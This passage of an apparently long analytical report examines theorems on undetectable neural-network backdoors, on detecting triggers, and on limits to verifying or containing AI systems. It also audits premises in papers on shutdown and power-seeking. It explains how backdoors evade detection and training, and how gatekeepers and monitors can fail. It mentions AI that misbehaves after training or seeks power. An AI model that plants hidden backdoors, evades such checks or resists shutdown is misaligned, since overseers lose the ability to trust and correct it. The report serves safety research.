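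The training method matters as much as the defender's computing power. The results about weights require the trainer to control the random numbers used in training. If the client supplies them and can verify that the rest of the training followed its instructions, it gets the honestly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this only helps a client who is buying computing power. It is much harder to check a company that also chooses how to train the model. Their proof for cosine features also assumes that no valid input lies too close to the boundary between the model's two answers.

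### Undetectability without a computational assumption

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result about weights that doesn't limit the defender's computing power. It concerns a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input that the model maps to almost the same output. The network can have many layers, but must meet three conditions:

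- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

The first of the theorem's two parts is that honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of complete models, so no defender, however powerful, has an advantage of more than about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, in telling them apart. This part needs no hardness assumption.

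The second part is that the trainer, using the key, can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are far closer together than any efficient algorithm could achieve without it. They are closer by a factor of about 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the distortion in the later layers. This part does assume that lattice problems are hard. Some hardness assumption is unavoidable, because anyone with unlimited time could find equally good pairs by searching.

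Cryptography is therefore needed only to keep other people from doing what the trainer can do, not to hide this backdoor. The 2022 results don't guarantee that other people can't do it. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that, in the version with cosine features, people without the key can efficiently outperform the trainer.

The new theorem refutes the general claim that a backdoor can be undetectable from the weights only if some problem is hard. It doesn't show that the lattice assumption is unnecessary in the 2022 theorem, which covers different networks and a different kind of backdoor. The new theorem also uses a weaker standard of undetectability. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple, efficient test with an advantage of about √(m/n), which is large enough that the backdoor wouldn't count as undetectable under the 2022 definition.

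For example, suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best test has an advantage of about 10%, so it would be right about 55% of the time instead of 50%. If the same company had independently tampered with a few hundred models, a defender could test them all and become fairly confident of the tampering, by this report's estimate. The theorem covers only a single model, which is another framework assumption.

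Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the same mathematics. Only the trainer can produce such pairs, so a developer could use one to prove that they trained a model.

### The hardness hypotheses that fell in 2026

Nobody can prove that these problems are hard, so people believe it mainly because many attempts to solve them have failed. In 2026, that kind of evidence turned out to be unreliable for several well-known hypotheses.

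In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two hardness hypotheses with a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM hypothesis concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest routes. The backdoor theorems don't use either hypothesis. The theorems require problems that have no efficient algorithm, and both of these problems already had one.

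Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that satisfiability problems, like those in the section on computer searches, take exponential time in the worst case even when each clause has only three entries. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The refutation removes the premise of every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't make any problem that fits in a computer's memory easier to solve.

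As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation doesn't show that P = NP. That question was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far from efficient, so one-way functions may exist even though the hypothesis is false.

The news about lattices is more relevant. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) uses ChatGPT to derive an attack from OpenAI's result. The attack's running time is only slightly below exponential, and Smart doesn't present it as practical.

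*Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude found an attack that is much faster in theory. The attack runs on a quantum computer and takes *quasi-polynomial* time, roughly n^(log n), on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Current encryption standards use such lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards.

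The backdoor theorems assume that problems on general lattices, which lack this extra structure, are hard. Anthropic found no faster attack on cryptosystems built from unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The 2022 theorem's lattice assumption would still formally hold if someone extended the new attack to all lattices, because n^(log n) eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. One version of the 2026 theorem, for networks whose first layer has a single output, needs a stronger assumption, that lattice problems resist even some algorithms much slower than efficient ones. An attack on general lattices that was as fast as the new one and ran on an ordinary computer would make that assumption false.

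If an efficient attack on all lattices appeared, the theorems would still be true, but the parts that assume hardness would be vacuous. The first part of the 2026 theorem would be unaffected. The trainer's backdoor would still be hidden, but others might also find the pairs of inputs it provides.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

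1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks an input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and must say which.

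A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

An efficient defence exists for small enough ε whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in the class from random examples. The defender repeatedly trains a new model on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs. Since the backdoor affects few inputs, most of these models are trained on none of them. The defender then compares the suspect function's output on the input in question with the majority output of the models, and flags the input if the two differ.

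For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence is even simpler. A decision tree processes each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender raises the alarm if the series is unusually long. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions. If the original and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger but on fewer than one in 2⁴⁰ inputs overall, the trigger must need more than 20 questions in at least one of them. That is probably the backdoored tree, because the attacker chose the original before the trigger was drawn at random.

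The order of the first two steps is a necessary premise, as Christiano and colleagues show with the class of functions that return "yes" for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that returns "yes" for the trigger, and a second function that returns "yes" for some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function from this class and an unrelated random input, so no defender could do better than guessing, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

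Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and a form of obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. This obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same length and behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

According to a check made for this report, any assumptions that yield this theorem must imply that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits any given set of examples. It could therefore learn such circuits, and an efficient defence would exist. Obfuscation alone isn't enough for the theorem, because obfuscation would also exist if P = NP. One could then replace each program with the first equivalent one in a standard list.

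Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and misbehaves when it detects that training is over. The trigger for such a system need not be random, so the game's most important premise may fail. But developers would have records of the whole training process, which the defender in the game doesn't have.

### Removing the effect without detection

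Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. For models whose outputs are numbers within a fixed range, the user runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Two inputs that are much closer together than the typical size of the noise then get almost the same result, so a small change to the input can no longer reverse the answer. This holds whatever the trainer did to the model. The averaged model also stays accurate if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is smooth enough.

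The main premise is that the user knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. A trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to block those changes might make the model useless. Averaging also wouldn't remove the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, because it makes the outputs for nearby inputs more similar but doesn't separate two inputs that the model already treats alike.

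Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every neural network of a certain kind has an equivalent network of similar size that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged.

Christiano and colleagues describe related 2024 work by Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, in which the defender tries to correct the model's answer instead of raising an alarm. The defender can do this efficiently when the function is close to a linear function or a polynomial. As with learnable classes in the game, the defence relies on knowing what kind of function the model is supposed to compute.

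## Claims that alignment is provably impossible

The backdoor theorems limit what a defender can learn about one suspect model. Several papers claim more broadly that nobody can prove that any advanced AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Most of them rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about computer programs.

### Rice's theorem and its premises

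Choose a property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and suppose that some programs have the property and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof shows that such a test would solve the halting problem:

1. Consider a program that runs forever without any output, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
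2. Choose a program Q that has the property.
3. To find out whether a program M stops on some input, write a new program that first runs M on that input without showing the result, and then does whatever Q does.
4. If M stops, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. If M never stops, the new program runs forever without output and lacks it. A test for the property would therefore reveal whether M stops.

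This report's own witnesses show that all six of the theorem's conditions are necessary. Where the table names no property, the property is "never outputs the word *harm*".

| Condition dropped | Witness |
|---|---|
| The test covers all programs | It covers only programs that take 8-bit inputs and stop within 1,000 steps, and it runs each of them on all 256 inputs |
| The property depends only on behaviour | "The code has at most 100 lines" |
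| Some programs have the property and some lack it | "Behaves like some program", for which the test always answers "yes" |
| The test is a program | An oracle |
| The test always answers "yes" or "no" | It answers "yes" if the code contains no output instruction, and "unknown" otherwise |
| The test is never wrong | It always answers "yes" |

The first condition is stronger than necessary, because the proof uses only the programs built in step 3.

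### From "no general test" to "no containment"

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Its *harming problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. The paper describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs whatever program it is given and, if that program stops, harms humans. A test for harm would reveal whether the given program stops, so no such test exists.

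To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program, that it can take any input, and that its language contains an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the *containment problem*, which is to allow a run if and only if it does no harm.

According to a check made for this report, these assumptions don't support that conclusion for any particular machine. A machine that runs every program it receives in isolation, and never uses the harmful instruction, meets all three, yet a test that always answers "harmless" is right about it. The proof depends on this possibility. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that running the received program can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. The isolated machine is also relevant to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*,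 which infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. All of the isolated machine's runs are harmless, even though no program can predict which of them will end.

One of the containment problem's two further premises is that the controller must decide before the run starts. In this setting all harm comes from a single labelled instruction. Without this premise, a monitor could let every program run and stop it just before that instruction, which would prevent all harm without interrupting any harmless run. Real harmful acts carry no label and may be very hard to recognise, but the theorem isn't about that difficulty.

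The other premise is that the controller must allow every harmless run. A controller that may block some harmless runs can allow only runs it can show to be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice we would have to accept some positive error rate, however small. Those errors could all be harmless runs that the controller blocks.

Alfonseca and colleagues explain that their result rules out only a single algorithm that works for every instance, and they note that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't settle the question.

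They illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew whether any five-state machine could beat the best one known, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that none can, which settled the question for every five-state machine even though the general problem is undecidable.

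### Choosing a system that can be checked

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The researchers acknowledge that Alfonseca and colleagues assume a machine that may run arbitrary programs, and answer that designers could build an AI that doesn't.

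The reply works because designers choose which program to build, and can choose one whose safety they can prove. The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs isn't quite enough, because HaltHarm is a particular program and no test can determine which inputs make it harm people, though nobody needs such a test to see that it is unsafe to use.

Banning arbitrary subroutines is also stricter than safety requires, as the isolated machine shows. This matters because AI agents now routinely write and run their own programs. CSER concedes that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

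Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building systems that are easier to check. They assume a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They then describe two methods:

- *Checking every input.* A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, one can run it on all 2^L of them and submit each output to the judge. This always gives an answer, but it takes far too long unless L is small.
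- *Filtering the output.* The judge examines each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard output that the judge accepts.

Melo and colleagues warn that an agent that calls a model in a loop may never stop, so they require a guarantee that it eventually reaches a final state, for example through a step counter.

According to a check made for this report, the first method needs inputs of bounded size as well as programs that always halt, and halting is not the more important premise. Suppose a program takes a number n as input, runs another program M for n steps, and outputs something harmful if M has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is harmless on every input only if M never stops, which no general test can determine.

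The second method doesn't need halting for safety, because if the model never finishes, the filter has nothing to release. Halting guarantees an answer. Safety depends on a correct judge, an acceptable output for every input, and no way around the filter. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and they stress that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned.

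### The strongest version that survives

Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that may answer "unknown". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows a limit that still applies to such a checker. In the paper, a gatekeeper reads programs and decides which ones may run. Its rulebook is *checkable* if every verdict comes with finite evidence that a program can verify. The gatekeeper may search for evidence for any length of time.

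| Requirement | Can a rulebook confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running the program until it performs the operation confirms any violation of the first requirement, but no finite record shows that a program will never perform it. For the third requirement, a finite record can confirm neither compliance nor violation, because it covers only finitely many requests and can't distinguish a slow answer from one that never comes.

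More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a category of visible behaviour exactly when a finite record settles each case and a program can list the records that do so.

Another theorem constructs a safe program that a given rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for evidence by which the rulebook would approve it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it can't approve this one, so the program searches forever and is safe. Its code is longer than the rulebook's by only a constant amount. Someone who knows that the rulebook is reliable can add the program to it, but the enlarged rulebook then fails to approve another safe program.

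Limiting programs to T steps removes the undecidability, because a checker can run each program for T steps, but checking may not save time. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finished well before the limit would be wrong about that program. Any checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on some short program, and in the worst case it has little advantage over running programs in a sandbox.

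For a system that runs arbitrary programs, the surviving claim is that no algorithm can approve every harmless program in advance without also approving some harmful ones, even if it is allowed to run forever on the harmful ones. This result does not apply to an algorithm that may reject some harmless programs. According to Pérez-Acle, such an algorithm needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

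The title of Pérez-Acle's paper doesn't overstate its theorem. The paper says it doesn't claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and its simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The theorem can be escaped with time limits, complete finite models, or a language that can state the requirements but provides no way to check them. Allowing the checker to toss coins doesn't help. These results come close to giving a witness for the necessity of each premise.

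### A trilemma with an unlisted premise

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, also tests which conditions conflict. A *verifier* examines an AI system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal considers three conditions:

- *Soundness.* The verifier never approves a misaligned system.
- *Completeness.* It approves every aligned system.
- *Tractability.* It is efficient, in the sense used for the backdoor theorems.

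Agarwal's first theorem is that soundness and completeness rule out tractability. It assumes that P ≠ NP for feed-forward networks with ReLU units, and uses Rice's theorem for architectures that can run any program. The second theorem is that soundness and tractability rule out completeness. Both amount to the claim that the three conditions can't all hold, so they differ only in their assumptions. Without assuming that P ≠ NP, the second uses the fact that an efficient verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and that two systems can agree on all of those even though only one is aligned.

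In Agarwal's main example, each model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The model outputs 1 for inputs greater than θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A verifier that tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

But a verifier that may read θ need only compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal's definitions allow it, because the verifier receives the system as its input. The proof therefore needs an unlisted premise, that the verifier can only query the model. This premise may hold for an outside auditor, but not for a developer who has the weights.

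A further check made for this report showed that even a verifier that can only query the model needs just one input here. It queries the model at 0.05 and approves it if the output is 1, which happens exactly when θ is below 0.05. The only aligned model it misses is the one with θ = 0.05. Agarwal proves that n queries can miss aligned models across an interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)), but the proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries. The proof therefore also assumes that the verifier doesn't know what counts as aligned.

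Agarwal's claim that the two theorems describe independent barriers also depends on the premise about queries. Agarwal argues that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could efficiently determine whether a feed-forward ReLU network's output stays above some limit on every input, so the second theorem would be false for such networks. Proving the theorem for them without the premise about queries would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

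Agarwal gives a witness for each pair of conditions, but two of them need repair.

| Condition dropped | Agarwal's witness | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers, which can take exponential time | Works for bounded networks, but not for architectures that can run any program |
| Completeness | Tools that certify behaviour on a restricted range of inputs | Works; so does rejecting everything |
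| Soundness | Approval based on a proxy score, such as a learned reward | Fails if an aligned system can score badly; approving everything works |

For architectures that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no verifier that always answers is both sound and complete. Giving up tractability doesn't help there, because the theorem still holds if we only require the verifier to always answer. For feed-forward networks, if P ≠ NP, the three conditions do form a minimal inconsistent set, even when the verifier can read the weights. Agarwal's example also includes the verifier that approves everything.

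Agarwal tests the trilemma on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A sound and fast method certifies up to 49% of the region where the output should be safe, and gives no verdict from 64% upwards. This result only shows a weakness of that method, though Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the trilemma. The hidden units divide the plane along at most 32 lines, which create at most 529 regions. The output is linear within each region, so a computer only has to check the regions' corners, which it can do almost instantly.

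Agarwal limits the theorems in two ways. They don't apply if alignment means only passing a finite set of tests. The undecidability result also doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, although the hardness result for networks may still apply. Agarwal recommends that anyone who claims a system is safe should state which of the three conditions they have relaxed and which cases the guarantee covers.

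### Are safe systems vanishingly rare?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that aligning AI through machine learning involves a logical contradiction, and offers five kinds of theorems in support. It lists these assumptions: the system can implement any rule on a finite set of inputs, safety means safety in the worst case, risk never falls as the error rate rises, and society tolerates less error as AI becomes more capable.

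One theorem is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true under every assignment. The proof builds a system that is safe on an input exactly when a given formula is true for that input. So unless P = NP, no efficient checker works for every system, but a particular useful system may still be easy to check.

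Yao extends the theorem to systems that make some errors, if the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. But one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can test them one by one.

With more input bits, the theorem doesn't apply at that tolerance. Random testing can then estimate the error rate, and about three billion safe answers in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. Random testing doesn't address Yao's reason for focusing on the worst case, which is that capable systems seek out rare failures.

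Another of Yao's theorems is that robustly safe ReLU networks have *measure zero* among all parameter settings, so a random setting would have no chance of being safe. An example made for this report shows that this is false. Take a network with a single ReLU unit and inputs from 0 to 1, and suppose that outputs above 1 are unsafe. If the weight and the bias are both between −0.4 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8, and it stays within the limit even if an input shifts by 0.5. These settings fill a square with nonzero area, so a random setting has some chance of being safe. Yao's proof wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make a network unsafe even if it has a safety margin.

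Yao also claims that the safe set has measure zero when some error is allowed, but the paper's own data contradict this. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. The proof assumes that allowing more error makes the set of acceptable systems smaller, when it can only make it larger.

A related theorem concludes that training almost never reaches a safe system. Its axioms are that the set of safe systems is even thinner than measure zero implies, and that training paths miss sets that thin. Assuming both comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the second is doubtful because developers can aim training at safe behaviour.

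Yao calls AI development a form of engineering malpractice at one point, but elsewhere writes that the results are not a declaration of impossibility and suggests building systems that are safe by construction.

### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the approach of Melo and colleagues covers only one fixed system at a time. A general AI may rewrite itself, so Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee for every finite configuration it might adopt. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

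This theorem rules out one general method, but developers don't need to know what is true in every finite structure. They could check each new version before running it, or allow only changes that preserve the property they care about. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can check a single finite system, although not always efficiently.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves, using Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether its next change will preserve a given safety property. Gumbau Mezquita claims more broadly that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general.

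This counterexample is new to this report. Suppose version 1 of a system rewrites itself as version 2, version 2 as version 3, and so on. Version k runs any program it receives and passes on the answer, except that it replaces the answer 0 with k. Every version behaves differently and can run any program, but none ever answers 0. Anyone can therefore certify, for all future versions, that the system will never answer 0.

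Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and that adding supervisors therefore never solves the problem. In the counterexample, the supervisor is only a filter that checks whether a number is 0, not a general AI. Recognising real harm is much harder, but that is the problem of defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues had already identified.

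Gumbau Mezquita also uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given formal system. Designers don't have to choose one of those programs.

### Guardrails and borrowed theorems

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) also uses Gödel's theorem, to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. Vassilev's theorem is that for every checker there is some truth related to the prohibited prompts that the checker can't verify. In the proof, that truth is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n bits.

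That describes how far one can compress the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy prohibits exactly the prompts that contain the word "bomb". A simple text search enforces it perfectly, although many facts about the compressibility of the prohibited prompts remain unprovable. The proof also uses a short program that goes through the prohibited prompts one by one, so it assumes that a program can list them. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding harmful prompts, and recommends adding new ones to the policy as people discover them.

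Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, bases part of the case against solvability on earlier results, including those of Agarwal, Yao, and Alfonseca and colleagues. Großmann uses Yao's theorem about the difficulty of checking but not the one about measure zero. Großmann also explains that these are worst-case results, which don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Großmann claims only that nobody can guarantee alignment in general across open-ended conditions, which is weaker than the title suggests.

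Großmann's other arguments are that human values conflict and change, and that individually aligned systems can cause harm together. Neither depends on computability.

Großmann relies too heavily on some borrowed results. Großmann cites Alfonseca and colleagues for the claim that nobody can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm, but their theorem covers only predictions made before the run starts. Großmann also repeats Agarwal's claim that finite observations can't certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs, without mentioning that a verifier may be able to read the weights.

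## How often agent theorems come with this analysis, and what its absence costs

Among the papers in the previous section, only Agarwal's gives a witness for each of its main conditions. A search made for this report found no published count of how often theorems about agents come with such witnesses.

The nearest substitute is a survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists more than 40 results, from Gödel's theorems to limits on controlling superhuman AI. Its table gives each result's source, whether anyone has proved it, the kind of obstacle it describes, and whether it concerns formal models or data. It has no column for premises. A few entries carry a note such as "under strict assumptions", but the one for Alfonseca and colleagues' containment theorem does not, even though that theorem requires the controller to decide before the run starts and to allow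 every harmless run.

Brcic and Yampolskiy pay more attention to premises in the survey's text, and find that some theorems have implicit assumptions that limit their use. One proof is meant to show that people can't stay in control of a superior intelligence, where control means that the AI follows orders literally. They point out that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves, and they take this as a sign that the assumptions behind this notion of control need more work.

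One pair of entries covers both a theorem and some exceptions to it. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, every learning method does equally well on average if all possible problems are equally likely. The other entry records that some methods do better than others in continuous spaces and in coevolution, where candidate solutions compete with each other. The theorems do not apply to these cases because the problems have more structure, but the table classifies the cases like any other impossibility.

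Brcic and Yampolskiy hope that impossibility results will let researchers treat open questions as lists of constraints to satisfy. To do that, researchers would need to know which constraints they can drop and what becomes possible when they do.

### An audit of sixteen papers

The following audit was made for this report. It covers fifteen papers from earlier sections and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which a later part of this section describes. Each paper proves a theorem about what an agent will do, or about what a designer, observer or verifier can achieve. The grades concern its main theorem:

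- *Every*: the paper gives a witness for every premise it lists.
- *Some*: it gives a witness for at least one premise.
- *Discussion*: it discusses weakening, justifying or giving up premises, but gives no witness.
- *None*: it does none of this.

A case counts only if it is in the paper and works, so the witnesses that earlier sections added don't improve any grade.

| Topic | Paper | Grade | Evidence |
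|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Thornley | Discussion | Asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate each condition |
| Shutdown | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Some | A self-driving car shouldn't offer a toddler an off switch |
| Shutdown | Garber and colleagues | Some | In the File Deletion Game, an agent with private information shouldn't always wait |
| Shutdown | Krakovna and Kramar | Discussion | List six simplifying assumptions for future work to relax |
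| Shutdown | Nayebi | Discussion | Proposes five rewards instead of one, but the agent still maximises a single weighted sum |
| Power-seeking | Turner and Tadepalli | Some | An agent that always makes the same choice escapes the conclusion |
| Self-trust | Ahrenbach | Discussion | Proposes logics without introspection, but self-reference makes them inconsistent |
| Self-trust | Demski and colleagues | Discussion | Explain why they can't avoid a fairness premise |
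| Value inference | Armstrong and Mindermann | Some | In a contrived programming language, the true explanation is the simplest |
| Value inference | Rolland and colleagues | Some | Prove that their rank condition is necessary as well as sufficient |
| Reward | Skalse, Howe and colleagues | Some | A robot that cleans each room always or never can safely use an imperfect proxy |
| Backdoors | Goldwasser and colleagues | Some | A client who supplies the random numbers and checks the training gets an honest model |
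| Backdoors | Christiano, Hilton and colleagues | Some | An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can defeat every defender |
| Verification | Alfonseca and colleagues | Discussion | Explain that they rule out only a single algorithm for all cases |
| Verification | Agarwal | Some | Gives a verifier for each pair of conditions, but no witness for either of two further assumptions |
| Verification | Pérez-Acle | Some | Time limits remove the undecidability |

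No paper gives a witness for every premise it lists. Ten give at least one, and the other six only discuss their premises. Agarwal gives a witness for each of the three conditions of the trilemma, but not for all of its other premises.

The sample is small and not random. It favours papers with enough detail to examine, which may be why none got the lowest grade. The grades also reflect a single judgement, and a witness in an appendix would be easy to miss.

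A paper with a low grade can be just as useful. Thornley's question about training, for example, can help a designer more than a witness that nobody would want to build. Fuller analyses exist for self-trust, but they come from logicians such as Kurahashi, and Friedman and Sheard, who were studying provability and truth rather than artificial agents.

### What economists expect

Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of making group decisions, has an explicit norm for this analysis. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, begins with a user's guide to axiomatic research that covers the independence of axioms and common mistakes in formulating them. Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, argues that the main aim of such research is to understand what axioms imply in various combinations and where they conflict.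 Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, quote Thomson's advice to judge the seriousness of an impossibility theorem by replacing its axioms with weaker ones and seeing whether the impossibility persists.

*Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2013) shows what following the norm involves. It concerns people's judgements of how many times better one option is than another. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C, and an inconsistency index measures how far someone's judgements depart from this. The paper states that axioms must be consistent and independent, and gives an example for each of its five axioms. One example is an index, invented for the purpose, that counts every small inconsistency as zero.

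*Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023), which models choices about giving, has six axioms. Its appendix starts from one standard model and changes a single feature at a time, so that each example violates one axiom and satisfies the rest. One axiom has two halves, which are violated in separate examples, making seven examples in total. The appendix also names two conditions that the axioms imply.

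These papers are the norm's best examples, so they don't show how often economists follow it. Nobody seems to have checked whether each of Savage's postulates is necessary until Harju and colleagues did in 2023. Framework assumptions also tend to go untested. The paper on giving treats a further premise, positivity, as a background hypothesis and doesn't test it. Endriss and Schmidtlein treat the requirement that a voting rule handle every combination of votes as part of the rule's definition, not as an axiom.

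They also propose a way to measure how much each axiom contributes to a theorem. The *strength* of a set of axioms is the share of all possible rules that it excludes. An axiom's *contribution* is the strength it adds to the axioms before it, averaged over all orderings of the axioms.

For example, suppose two voters choose between two candidates. There are four combinations of votes, and for each a rule can elect either candidate or declare a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules. No rule treats both voters alike (anonymity), treats both candidates alike (neutrality) and never declares a tie (resoluteness), because the first two axioms force a tie when the voters disagree. The numbers in the table were calculated for this report.

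| Axiom | Rules that satisfy it | Witnesses for it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | 27 | 4 | 27% |
| Neutrality | 9 | 8 | 40% |
| Resoluteness | 16 | 3 | 33% |

All three axioms have witnesses, so they form a minimal inconsistent set.

This measure can't replace witnesses, because a redundant axiom can have a positive contribution. If we listed neutrality twice under different names, either copy would be redundant, but both would have the same positive contribution. Endriss and Schmidtlein measure how surprising a theorem is by dividing the combined strength of its axioms by the sum of their separate strengths. For an impossibility theorem, adding a redundant axiom lowers this ratio unless every rule satisfies the axiom.

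### How the power-seeking theorems lost a premise

The power-seeking theorems show what can happen when researchers re-examine a premise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as, roughly, the ability to do well under many different reward functions. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, for example by keeping options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

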